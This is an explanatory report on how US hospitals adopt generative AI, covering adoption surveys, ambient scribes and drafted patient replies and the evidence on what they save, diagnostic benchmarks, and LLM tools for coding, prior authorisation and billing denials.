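Hospitals that already used predictive AI were much quicker to adopt generative AI. In 2024, 53% of hospitals with machine-learning models in their EHR also used generative AI there, compared with 4.5% of hospitals with no predictive models. After adjustment, hospitals with machine-learning models were still 26 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI or planning to use it within a year.

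A bigger worry is that hospitals may have rushed into generative AI without knowing how to check it. Everson and colleagues looked at three checks on predictive models: testing them for accuracy on the hospital's own data, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. They counted a check only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its models.

| Checks on predictive models | Using generative AI in 2024 | Planning to within a year |
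|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters. That is true of hospitals that made one check compared with those that made all three, but hospitals that made no checks were the slowest of all, so the data don't show that less evaluation generally meant earlier adoption. The one-check group was also small, at about a tenth of hospitals with predictive AI. More likely, many hospitals with thorough checks wanted more evidence first and intended to start a year later, and Everson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

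By 2025, experience with predictive AI was no longer close to a prerequisite for using generative AI. About 31% of hospitals had no current predictive AI, and nearly 40% of those, or about one in eight hospitals overall, used generative AI. Part of the increase from 4.5% comes from counting tools outside the EHR.

### How the tools arrive

A hospital can buy a generative tool from a separate company or switch one on inside its EHR, or its staff can start using one on their own. Staff-led use is the hardest to count because the AHA asks what the hospital uses, and the person who answers may not know that doctors are consulting OpenEvidence on their phones.

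Buying an AI tool separately from the EHR means another contract, another security review and usually some work to connect the tool to patients' charts. Two-thirds of the leaders in the Qventus survey said limited IT resources were an obstacle to managing several AI vendors, and about half spent 11% to 25% of their IT capacity on vendors and integration. A feature inside the EHR avoids much of this. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with AI from their EHR vendor used AI for about 2.5 more purposes than similar hospitals without it.

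Many executives therefore look to the EHR vendor first. Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026) covers 112 senior executives at health systems that use Epic, surveyed between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 71% said they were "Epic-first", meaning they choose Epic's products whenever possible. The other 29% compared Epic and outside vendors on equal terms. Pennic's *Redesign Health Study* (2026) reports that Epic received an average of 57% of these systems' budgets for clinical and administrative software.

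The 71% applies only to Epic's customers, and the sample is unusual even for them. More than half of the executives worked at for-profit systems, although only about 13% of US hospitals are for-profit. Redesign Health also has an interest in the subject. Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* describes it as a venture capital and technology firm, and Redesign Health wrote the report for founders and investors.

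The Qventus survey seems to point the other way. It asked leaders to choose between waiting 18 months for an EHR feature and installing an outside product in three months with a guaranteed return. Only 22% would wait, down from 52% in 2025. But real products don't come with guaranteed returns, and Qventus sells outside products. The two results can also both be true, since a hospital may prefer Epic's version of a tool when one exists but be unwilling to wait for Epic to build one.

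That would also explain why hospitals still get so much generative AI from outside companies. Many bought scribes before Epic announced its own, and some may now switch. In HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster*, Kevin Coloton, who runs a billing management company, describes a preference for dropping a separate vendor once a larger integrated one offers something "close to equivalent".

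The central IT department doesn't always choose which AI tools to buy. In the Redesign Health survey, 52% of executives said that department heads had full autonomy to buy, and 43% said that AI tools tend to start in departmental budgets before moving to the central one. Redesign Health says that a central AI committee will often still review these purchases. Departmental buying is one way a tool can be in routine use in one department and unknown in another.

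Hospitals that use Epic's EHR can now buy a chatbot separately from OpenAI and use it through the EHR. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its chatbot for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, in January 2026 and connected it to Epic in September. Authorised clinicians can use it to retrieve and summarise a patient's records, either in ChatGPT or inside some of Epic's screens, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. A doctor could use it before an appointment to see what has changed since the patient's last visit. Hospitals that have banned staff from pasting charts into public chatbots could offer it as an approved alternative.

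HLTH's *OpenAI Integrates ChatGPT With Epic EHRs* (2026) reports that UCSF Health was still piloting the integration in September. According to *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026), five health system leaders, including Craig Kwiatkowski, chief information officer at Cedars-Sinai, set the same condition for trusting it. Clinicians can check ChatGPT's summaries because it can direct them to the underlying chart entries, but checking uses up some of the time a summary is supposed to save.

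## Tools that write visit notes and patient messages, and what they save

The best studies suggest that an ambient scribe saves a clinician about 15 minutes on notes per full day of seeing patients. Clinicians who have one also tend to report less burnout, although the time saved looks too small to explain the difference. The evidence for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages is weaker, and they may save no time once a clinician has checked them.

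### From conversation to signed note

A visit with an AI scribe starts with consent. The Permanente Medical Group, Kaiser Permanente's physician group in Northern California, gave patients a one-page handout and put up posters, and its doctors asked for consent before recording, according to AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. Few patients seem to mind being recorded. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that only 22 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, declined during a trial at the University of Wisconsin. A more likely problem than a patient refusing is that nobody asks for consent from a relative who came along.

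The clinician then starts an app, often on a phone, and talks to the patient as usual. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, describes how software detects the speech, separates the speakers and produces a transcript. The typical error is a misheard word, such as "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen". The software can also confuse the speakers and attribute to the patient a symptom that the patient's husband was describing. The Hospitalist reports that in one comparison AI scribes performed worst when there was background noise or the clinician wore a mask.

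Next, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a note with the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan. The model may omit something that mattered, such as a passing remark about a fall, or invent a finding. For example, notes about a cough usually mention that the lungs sounded clear, so a model may add that line even if the doctor never listened to the chest. An invented finding is hard to spot because it looks like something the doctor would have written.

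Clinicians are supposed to catch errors by reading and editing the draft. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey et al., 2026), clinicians in one medical group reported that 84% of notes needed edits to less than a quarter of the text. This may mean the drafts were good, but a clinician who skims a draft will also report few edits.

Finally, the clinician signs the note and the EHR files it. If the clinician signs without reading it, every earlier error goes into the chart, where other doctors, billing staff and any AI tool that summarises the chart may rely on it.

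### How much time scribes save

The largest time saving in circulation is Permanente's estimate that AI scribes saved its doctors 15,791 hours of documentation between October 2023 and December 2024. *AI scribes save 16K documentation hours at Permanente Medical Group*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 7,260 physicians used the tool in 2,576,627 visits. That is about 22 seconds per visit, or 2.2 hours per physician over roughly 15 months. At that rate, a doctor would need more than 160 visits a day to save the daily hour at the keyboard described in the AMA's headline, though the headline may refer to the most enthusiastic users.

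AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (2025) converts the 15,791 hours saved into 1,794 eight-hour days. The correct figure is about 1,974, so the published one probably has two digits swapped.

Use was very uneven, which the average doesn't show. In Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical visit note taking*, nearly 3,500 of the physicians used a scribe in at least 100 visits, so more than half used it in fewer. Some of them probably started late, and others probably tried it and stopped.

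Tests outside real clinics can suggest much larger savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of simulated primary care visits without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, a 69% reduction, but the visits as a whole did not become significantly shorter.

#### The study at five academic centres

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled study. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 1,809 got a scribe and 6,772 served as the comparison group. Garewal describes it as a study of 1,800 clinicians, which counts only those who got a scribe.

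The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among clinicians who got a scribe with the change over the same period among those who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, the adopters' documentation time fell by about 0.11 hours while everyone else's rose by 0.11 hours, a gap of 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes. The gap was 16 minutes after the researchers adjusted for each clinician's baseline, the month and the number of visits. Total time in the EHR fell by 13 minutes.

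The 16 minutes saved is about 3% of an eight-hour day of scheduled patient care. Rotenstein and colleagues also report a 3.0% reduction, but theirs is 13.4 minutes as a share of the total time adopters had been spending in the EHR, which was 7.4 hours for every eight hours of scheduled care. (The 7.4 hours is so high because it includes evenings and days off.) Adopters had been spending 2.7 hours on documentation alone, and 16 minutes is 10% of that.

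Total EHR time fell by slightly less than documentation time, which suggests that doctors used some of the saved minutes for other work in the chart. The researchers mention checking documentation, answering messages and reviewing test results as possibilities, but didn't measure this. Work outside scheduled hours fell by only three minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

The study is also the source of the claim that doctors with scribes see about one extra patient every two weeks (the adjusted figure is 0.49 visits a week). Raw average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 for other clinicians, so "extra" means that adopters lost fewer visits than their colleagues did.

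At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the adjustment missed. But the researchers also counted everyone who received access, including people who hardly used it, which lowers the average. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half their visits. Those clinicians saved 27 minutes of documentation and saw about one more patient a week than non-adopters. A hospital can't expect the same result from requiring everyone to use a scribe that often, because the clinicians who use it most are probably the ones it suits best.

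#### Randomised trials

Randomised trials assign scribes by chance, so keen volunteers don't skew the comparison. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe for two months from November 2024. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without a scribe. Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

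The UCLA physicians used their scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the trial measures the effect of offering a scribe more than that of using one. DAX had also shown little benefit in an earlier non-randomised controlled study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?* reports that 112 primary care clinicians who used DAX at Atrium Health in mid-2023 spent about as long in the EHR as 103 who didn't. Both studies tested versions that are now two or three years old, and newer ones may well do better.

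The Wisconsin trial found a larger saving. Afshar and Baumann randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves that started using a scribe called Abridge at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Clinicians using Abridge spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, with a plausible range of 10 to 33, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. Work outside scheduled hours fell by half an hour a day, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily observations.

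The difference between the UCLA and Wisconsin results is probably due largely to how often clinicians used the tool. To join the Wisconsin trial, clinicians had to be willing to use it, and the typical participant used it for 71% of notes. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (2026), a review, also cites a randomised trial in which clinicians tried two AI scribes in turn and spent less time on notes.

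Reviews that pool the research give less clear results. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload but judged the studies to be generally low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) rates the evidence on time as low certainty, and its pooled estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate loss. Still, the two largest controlled estimates are fairly close, at 16 and 22 minutes, so the average benefit for regular users is unlikely to be as low as zero or as high as an hour.

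#### What the minutes are worth

Time savings of this size bring in little money through extra visits. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate the added revenue at $167 per adopter per month, or about $2,000 a year, at Medicare rates, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. Some of that revenue may come from higher billing codes rather than additional patients.

A hospital can save much more if it was already paying people to take notes. At Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes (usually people listening in remotely) fell from 250 to 35. Costs dropped by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. Most clinicians never had a human scribe, so few hospitals could repeat this across their whole staff.

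### Burnout

Burnout seems to improve more than the time saved would suggest. The most quoted figure comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with an AI scribe, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. But the study had no comparison group, and over such a short period the tool's novelty could account for some of the change.

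The randomised trials found similar but more modest results. At UCLA, on a scale from 0 to 4, work exhaustion scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX, even though it saved physicians almost no time. They fell by 0.23 points with Nabla, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm both results. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Harvey and colleagues found no significant change in burnout.

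All these results come from questionnaires, and the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe. People who hoped for a tool may report feeling better because they got it, which could explain part of the effect. But the tool may also make the day less tiring, even if it isn't any shorter, because doctors no longer have to remember and type everything during a conversation. In interviews after the trial, ten of the Wisconsin clinicians described feeling less stressed and giving patients more attention. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also value moving time from note-writing to other work, even if their total time in the EHR hardly changes.

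### Errors in the notes

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that both scribes "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies. They also reported one mild adverse event. These reports are useful because they come from live visits, but they cover only the errors that physicians noticed.

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, then asked 30 raters to score the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, on accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) puts the largest gap at 23 points on a 50-point scale.

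The gap is large, but the AI notes were unedited drafts. In a clinic, the doctor would correct the draft before signing it, so the fair comparison would be between the corrected draft and the note a busy doctor writes in the evening without AI. The study shows how much correction the drafts may need.

The 7,966 notes by clinicians in the Wisconsin trial scored much higher, with 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The two studies scored notes differently, which makes their results less contradictory. The Wisconsin team used an LLM as a judge, which may be lenient towards text that resembles its own, while the Veterans study used human raters. The Wisconsin evaluation also had no equivalent set of human notes, so its high scores don't show that the scribe matched a doctor.

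A scribe's quality can also change after a hospital has tested it, because the vendor can update the software without notice. Afshar and Baumann point out this risk, but they found no such drift during their trial.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have reason to want help with patients' messages. Garewal reports that the number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, and that the average sender went from 2.2 messages a year to 5.4. Garewal's source is an unnamed "large cross-sectional analysis", so the figures are hard to check. If both figures cover the same patients, nearly all the growth came from people writing more often, since 5.4 is about 145% more than 2.2.

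A drafting tool works from less material than a scribe does. When a patient's message arrives, the software sends it to an LLM, typically with some information from the patient's chart, and the LLM drafts a reply. The clinician can edit the draft or start over before sending the answer. The draft may misstate what is in the chart, or give a confident answer when the clinician would have wanted to know more. If the clinician sends it without reading it, the patient receives any mistakes it contains.

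The measured time saving is small. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that an average reply takes nearly five minutes. A doctor who answers 30 messages a day would save about ten minutes. The researchers caution that the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out the saving.

Some of the problem may lie with particular products. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic's tool with drafts from two systems that a hospital ran itself. Clinicians rated the drafts from the hospital's systems higher and thought they would need less editing. The differences were larger for completeness and empathy than for correctness. The comparison used only 51 selected messages to one specialty, and some drafts raised concerns about their clinical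 advice.

#### What the Dartmouth study tested

Garewal's point about accuracy comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Dartmouth College, collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural health system, dating from 2020 to 2024. They trained models on all but 2,000 of these and took the test messages from those 2,000.

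Seegmiller and colleagues tested six models dating from 2024 or 2025. They call three of them commercial: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released for others to download. The other three, Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B, are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Garewal describes all six as commercial. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers gave the three larger models only 100 partly synthetic messages.

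Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a portal that uses AI to draft responses. But the researchers tested models that the health system wasn't using for live messages. The models drafted replies afterwards, and the researchers compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message.

To estimate how much editing a draft would need, the researchers trained another LLM to match the sentences in the two texts. They then calculated two shares:

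- Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep.
- Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.

The final score is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high. If a draft has five sentences, the clinician would keep one, and that sentence covers half of what the clinician wanted to write, then P is 0.2, R is 0.5, and the score is about 0.29.

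Gemini scored highest, at 0.26, when it was given instructions about what good replies contain. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would delete about 80% of the draft and still write more than half of the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed in the announcement that a draft would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it.

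This score is not a failure rate, because a medically sound draft can still score badly. The score counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one, though deleting is much quicker. More importantly, clinicians differ in what they would put in a reply. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, it scored only 0.24, so Gemini's drafts were about as close to what a given clinician wanted as a colleague's reply would have been.

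#### What the drafts got wrong

The content of the drafts is more telling. The table shows the share of replies from clinicians and from the three small models that included each kind of content. The models wrote replies with and without a short description of the themes clinicians look for.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models, no guidance | Models told the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
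| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| Plans for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 79% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 95% |

Without guidance, the models' drafts almost never included a question, and they included assessments and plans far more often than clinicians' replies did. In an example from the Dartmouth announcement, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she had constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

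NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), a public radio report, says in its full headline that AI "overdiagnoses and overtreats". Seegmiller and colleagues write only that so much unprompted assessment and planning can lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. No patient in the study received a diagnosis or treatment because of a draft.

The researchers developed a training method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, organised by theme, and it helped somewhat. On the partly synthetic messages, it raised the small models' average editing score from 0.16 to 0.20, and the best of them reached 0.25, almost level with Gemini. The 33% improvement in the announcement is therefore a relative gain from a low starting score.

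The study didn't time anyone, so Garewal's statement that heavy editing can take longer than writing from scratch rests on Burdick's judgement. That judgement is reasonable, but Burdick also said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The team plans to measure editing time next.

### Why a good diagnostician can write a poor draft

Sarah Preum, who helped lead the Dartmouth study, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Three months later, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results that seem to contradict this. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

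MAI-DxO runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis before settling on one. Park (2026) reports for the South Korean outlet iNews24 that the 304 hard cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine, and that physicians working without references solved 22% of them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

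The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, but hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or a team, so the 36% doesn't measure how well hospitals diagnose hard cases. The AI's lead is still very large, and it's difficult to reconcile with the idea that AI can't reason about medicine.

The Dartmouth data don't really support that idea. The table above describes small models that the researchers prompted for a reply, and a model with only one chance to reply will tend to answer the message. A short list of themes was enough to raise the share of drafts with a question about symptoms from 2% to 26%. MAI-DxO asks questions because Microsoft built it to. Preum's sentence describes the drafts fairly, but it goes too far as a description of AI.

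Microsoft's result is just as weak a guide to how a drafting tool will perform in a live record. In the simulation, the system can get more information by asking another question or ordering another test, but a drafting tool has only the patient's message and whatever the software has taken from the chart, which may be out of date or missing a key fact. Each test case also has a known answer to score against, whereas a reply to a patient does not, as shown by how poorly one clinician's replies match another's.

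The patients are different too. The New England Journal publishes cases because something unusual was wrong, so a system does well on them by looking hard for a rare disease. Most people who write to their doctor about nausea don't have one, and a system that looks just as hard for one could send them messages that raise alarming possibilities and suggest unnecessary tests. In a simulation, the only harm is simulated spending, but in a hospital the patient reads the message and it stays in the record.

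Scribes are even further from diagnosis. Vincent Liu, chief data officer at The Permanente Medical Group, has stressed that its scribe makes no decisions or recommendations about care. It is meant to record what the doctor and patient said. An AI with excellent medical knowledge is a worse scribe if it adds a finding that nobody mentioned, even one that fits the illness.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients do better. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital.

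## Generative AI in hospital billing

In hospital billing, generative AI mostly reads charts and drafts text. It looks for conditions that doctors treated but didn't record as diagnoses, proposes billing codes, and writes requests and appeals to insurers for staff to check. About two in five health systems were piloting or using it for this work in 2025. The return is easier to measure than an AI scribe's, but much of it is money insurers would otherwise have kept, so a hospital's gain doesn't necessarily save anyone else money.

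### One hospital stay, from insurance check to payment

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan needs a hip replacement. Her plan requires approval in advance and, like traditional Medicare, pays by diagnosis group. After the operation her kidneys work poorly for two days, and the ward doctor gives her extra fluids.

Before a patient arrives, a registration clerk confirms that the patient's insurance is active, traditionally on the insurer's website or by phone. *The Revenue Cycle of the Future* (Loeffler, 2026), a report for the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), describes hospitals exploring software that corrects missing or wrong patient details, and predictive models that flag risky accounts when the patient books. Little of this technology is generative, apart from the chatbots and voice agents that handle calls. The clerk still has to resolve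 any mismatch.

Next, the surgeon's staff ask the plan to authorise the operation, which usually means gathering records and following up by phone and email. An LLM can draft the request from the chart. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three LLMs write 135 letters for 45 invented cases. The models' average scores ranged from 11.7 to 12.0 out of 12, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. But the letters often lacked billing codes or didn't say how long the authorisation should last. Those gaps look fixable, since a hospital's own software can supply the codes. No insurer judged the letters, so the scores don't measure how many requests insurers would approve. The doctor or a staff member would check the draft before submitting it.

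During the stay, doctors write and sign their notes, perhaps with a scribe's help. If a doctor records an abnormal blood test and the fluids given but never writes "acute kidney injury", the hospital can't yet bill for that diagnosis, because coders aren't allowed to infer a diagnosis from a lab result.

A clinical documentation improvement (CDI) specialist, often a nurse, looks for gaps like this. The specialist reads everything a coder reads, plus lab results, imaging, vital signs and medications, according to AKASA, a company that sells generative AI for billing. In *Generative AI delivers new revenue cycle value for Cleveland Clinic*, a Becker's Hospital Review article sponsored by AKASA, one of the company's founders says no US health system can afford to review every chart this way. An LLM can screen them all and flag that the blood test has no matching diagnosis. The specialist decides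 whether to ask the doctor about it, and the doctor decides whether the patient had a kidney injury.

After discharge, a coder turns the chart into billing codes. At Cleveland Clinic, staff typically reviewed more than 100 documents per case and chose from more than 140,000 codes, which could take up to an hour (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). An LLM can propose codes and show the passages that support each one, and the coder then accepts or rejects them. For doctors' fees in outpatient clinics, the clinician may review the codes instead. *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026) describes a tool that suggests charge codes from the visit conversation and leaves final approval to the clinician.

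This arrangement needs coders who know enough to reject a plausible but wrong suggestion. Gerard Brogan, chief revenue officer at Northwell Health, told Loeffler that attracting people into coding is getting harder because they can see how many companies are trying to automate it.

Billing staff then check the claim and send it to the plan. AI at this step is mostly predictive. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a test on a year of professional claims, which cover doctors' fees rather than the hospital's own charges. The insurer had denied 46,101 of 139,615 claim lines. Reviewing the 20% of lines that the model rated riskiest before submission would have caught 23,189 of the denials, but also led to 4,734 unnecessary reviews. Staff couldn't necessarily have fixed every line they caught.

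The plan might pay for the new hip but refuse the extra payment for the kidney injury, saying that the chart doesn't support it. Staff used to find such denials by looking up claims one at a time on the insurer's website. Software can now check the claims, and an LLM can draft an appeal that quotes the chart. Appeal letters were an early use of AI at UMC Health System in Lubbock, Texas, according to HFMA, even though the health system was mostly occupied with installing Epic. A staff member has to check the letter before sending it, with a doctor's help if the dispute is medical.

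When an insurer pays a claim, an analyst checks the payment against the contract, because insurers sometimes pay less than the agreed rate. *Pattern Intelligence* (2026) describes a system, in use at several hospitals, that groups similar underpayments and denials and uses an LLM to interpret the patterns. The analyst can then appeal, correct a recurring coding error, or raise the problem when the contract is up for renewal. In every configuration tested, the system failed to group a long tail of expensive, one-off denials, so people still have to look for those individually.

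### How many health systems use it for billing

Garewal's two adoption figures come from surveys that HFMA ran with companies that sell AI products to hospital finance departments. AKASA commissioned the survey behind the 80% figure, and PayZen, which sells AI-based payment plans for patients, partnered with HFMA on the one behind the 37% figure.

AKASA's *Health Systems See Promise in Generative AI for Documentation* (2025) covers 519 finance chiefs and revenue cycle leaders, surveyed in April 2025. Eighty percent were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI in the revenue cycle. Fierce Healthcare's *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges* reports that 39% were exploring it and about 40% were piloting or implementing it. Exploring can mean only watching a sales demonstration, so the 80% figure measures interest more than use.

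The 80% is 22 points higher than the 2023 figure of 58%. AKASA reports a 38% increase, which Garewal misstates as a "38-point jump" in under two years. The two figures also measure different things, because the 58% were "actively considering" generative AI in the revenue cycle, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital leaders honing in on revenue cycle for generative AI*.

PayZen's *State of Healthcare Affordability* (2026) surveyed 205 revenue cycle leaders and found that 37% of health systems already use generative AI in the revenue cycle. The share was 48% among systems with at least $5 billion in annual patient revenue and 24% among those with less than $1 billion. AKASA's 80% also includes respondents who are still exploring generative AI. Excluding them leaves 40%, which is close to PayZen's 37%.

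Another HFMA survey measured both exploration and implementation with a single question. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that also runs billing operations for hospitals, reports the results in *2026 Revenue Cycle Management Trends* (2026), which covers 191 executives surveyed in late 2025. About 42% were exploring AI or automation in the revenue cycle but had implemented nothing, 39% had tools for particular tasks, and 2% had integrated them across the whole cycle. In total, 84% were at least exploring and 41% had implemented something, although this survey also counted automation that isn't AI.

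| Survey | When | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA and AKASA | April 2025 | 519 | Exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI | 80% |
| HFMA and AKASA | April 2025 | 519 | Piloting or implementing generative AI | About 40% |
| HFMA and Guidehouse | Late 2025 | 191 | Have implemented AI or automation | 41% |
| HFMA, in Loeffler | February 2026 | 95 | AI at scale across several functions | 27% |
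| HFMA, in Loeffler | February 2026 | 95 | Piloting AI in select areas | 53% |
| HFMA and PayZen | Published May 2026 | 205 | Using generative AI | 37% |

HFMA's own poll from February 2026 gives a much higher total, with 80% piloting AI or using it at scale. It had only 95 respondents and asked about AI of any kind, so it's weaker evidence on generative AI. In the AHA's 2025 survey, 45% of hospitals used generative AI to suggest billing codes. That could be higher than PayZen's 37% simply because large health systems adopt earlier and own many hospitals each.

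#### The 45% figure for denials

Garewal also reports that 45% of health systems apply AI to denials, as does PayZen's own press release, *Healthcare Financial Pressures Mount as 73% of Systems Elevate Patient Payment Balances* (2026). The figure almost certainly describes only the systems that already use generative AI. In the full report, the chart of uses is headed "% of systems using AI" and puts use for denials at 70% among small systems. Only 24% of small systems use generative AI in the revenue cycle at all, so the 70% can't be a share of all small systems.

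If 45% of the 37% use it for denials, that is about 17% of all health systems. A separate survey by the data company Experian supports a number in this range, with 14% of 250 people with billing responsibilities using AI on denials, according to HFMA's *AI adoption in healthcare finance lags despite claims process promise* (2025).

The 45% probably comes from a small sample too. Every percentage in PayZen's chart is a multiple of 10 for small and mid-sized systems and a multiple of 5 for large ones. That would fit a sample of 10 small, 10 mid-sized and 20 large systems, which would make the 45% 18 out of 40 respondents.

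### What named hospitals report

Cleveland Clinic introduced AKASA's coding tool at all its US locations over four months in 2025. Bob Gross, who directs financial analysis there, described the first 60 days in an AKASA-sponsored article. The tool found possible missed diagnoses in about 15% of the inpatient cases it reviewed, and coders accepted half of its recommendations. If each flagged case had one recommendation, its recommendations changed the coding of about one case in 13. The rejections suggest that coders were exercising judgement and that letting the tool code by itself would have caused problems.

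Cleveland Clinic had seen no increase in denials linked to the new codes. That is encouraging, but insurers can challenge a claim long after paying it. Another clinic page on the project describes the challenge as "balancing the hype with the reality of AI capabilities".

AKASA's *Cleveland Clinic leads in GenAI accuracy* lists $3 million in net new revenue per 10,000 discharges and $9,000 per confirmed opportunity, as results from "leading health systems". Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 333 confirmed opportunities per 10,000 discharges, or 3.3%. That is less than half the rate at which Cleveland Clinic's coders seem to have accepted changes. The figures may come from different hospitals, or many of the accepted codes may not have affected payment. In either case, it would be a mistake to estimate Cleveland Clinic's revenue gain by multiplying $9,000 by its acceptance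 rate.

Nebraska Methodist Health System, another AKASA customer, used AI to check claim status and then to review coding before billing. Its chief financial officer, Jeff Francis, calls the coding tool a "second set of eyes". HMP Global, summarising an interview with Francis, reports that the project increased revenue and that coders still make the final decision.

Estimates of the staff time saved at Nebraska Methodist vary widely. According to Fierce Healthcare, AKASA's case study credits the software with the work of nearly 14 full-time employees, but also with saving 5,559 hours over eight months, which is the work of about four. Francis told Fierce Healthcare that the software had freed up eight full-time employees, and the HMP Global summary gives a figure of 24 over two years. These figures may cover different periods and tasks. The health system began working with AKASA in 2019,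 so older kinds of automation probably account for some of the savings. Francis says the health system moved staff to harder claims rather than cutting jobs.

#### Studies by researchers

Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital built its own billing models, have published a more sceptical account of LLMs. In *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two of the in-house models, which aren't LLMs, with GPT-4 on 2,970 clinic notes. The models had to predict whether human coders had assigned a code for chronic kidney disease or heart failure. The in-house models were right about 95% of the time for both conditions, while GPT-4 was right 89% of the time for kidney disease and 75% for heart failure.

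The comparison favoured the in-house models because the test notes came from the dataset the researchers had used to develop them. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The study is better evidence that a hospital can get good results from a small model built for one task than it is evidence that current LLMs are bad at medical coding.

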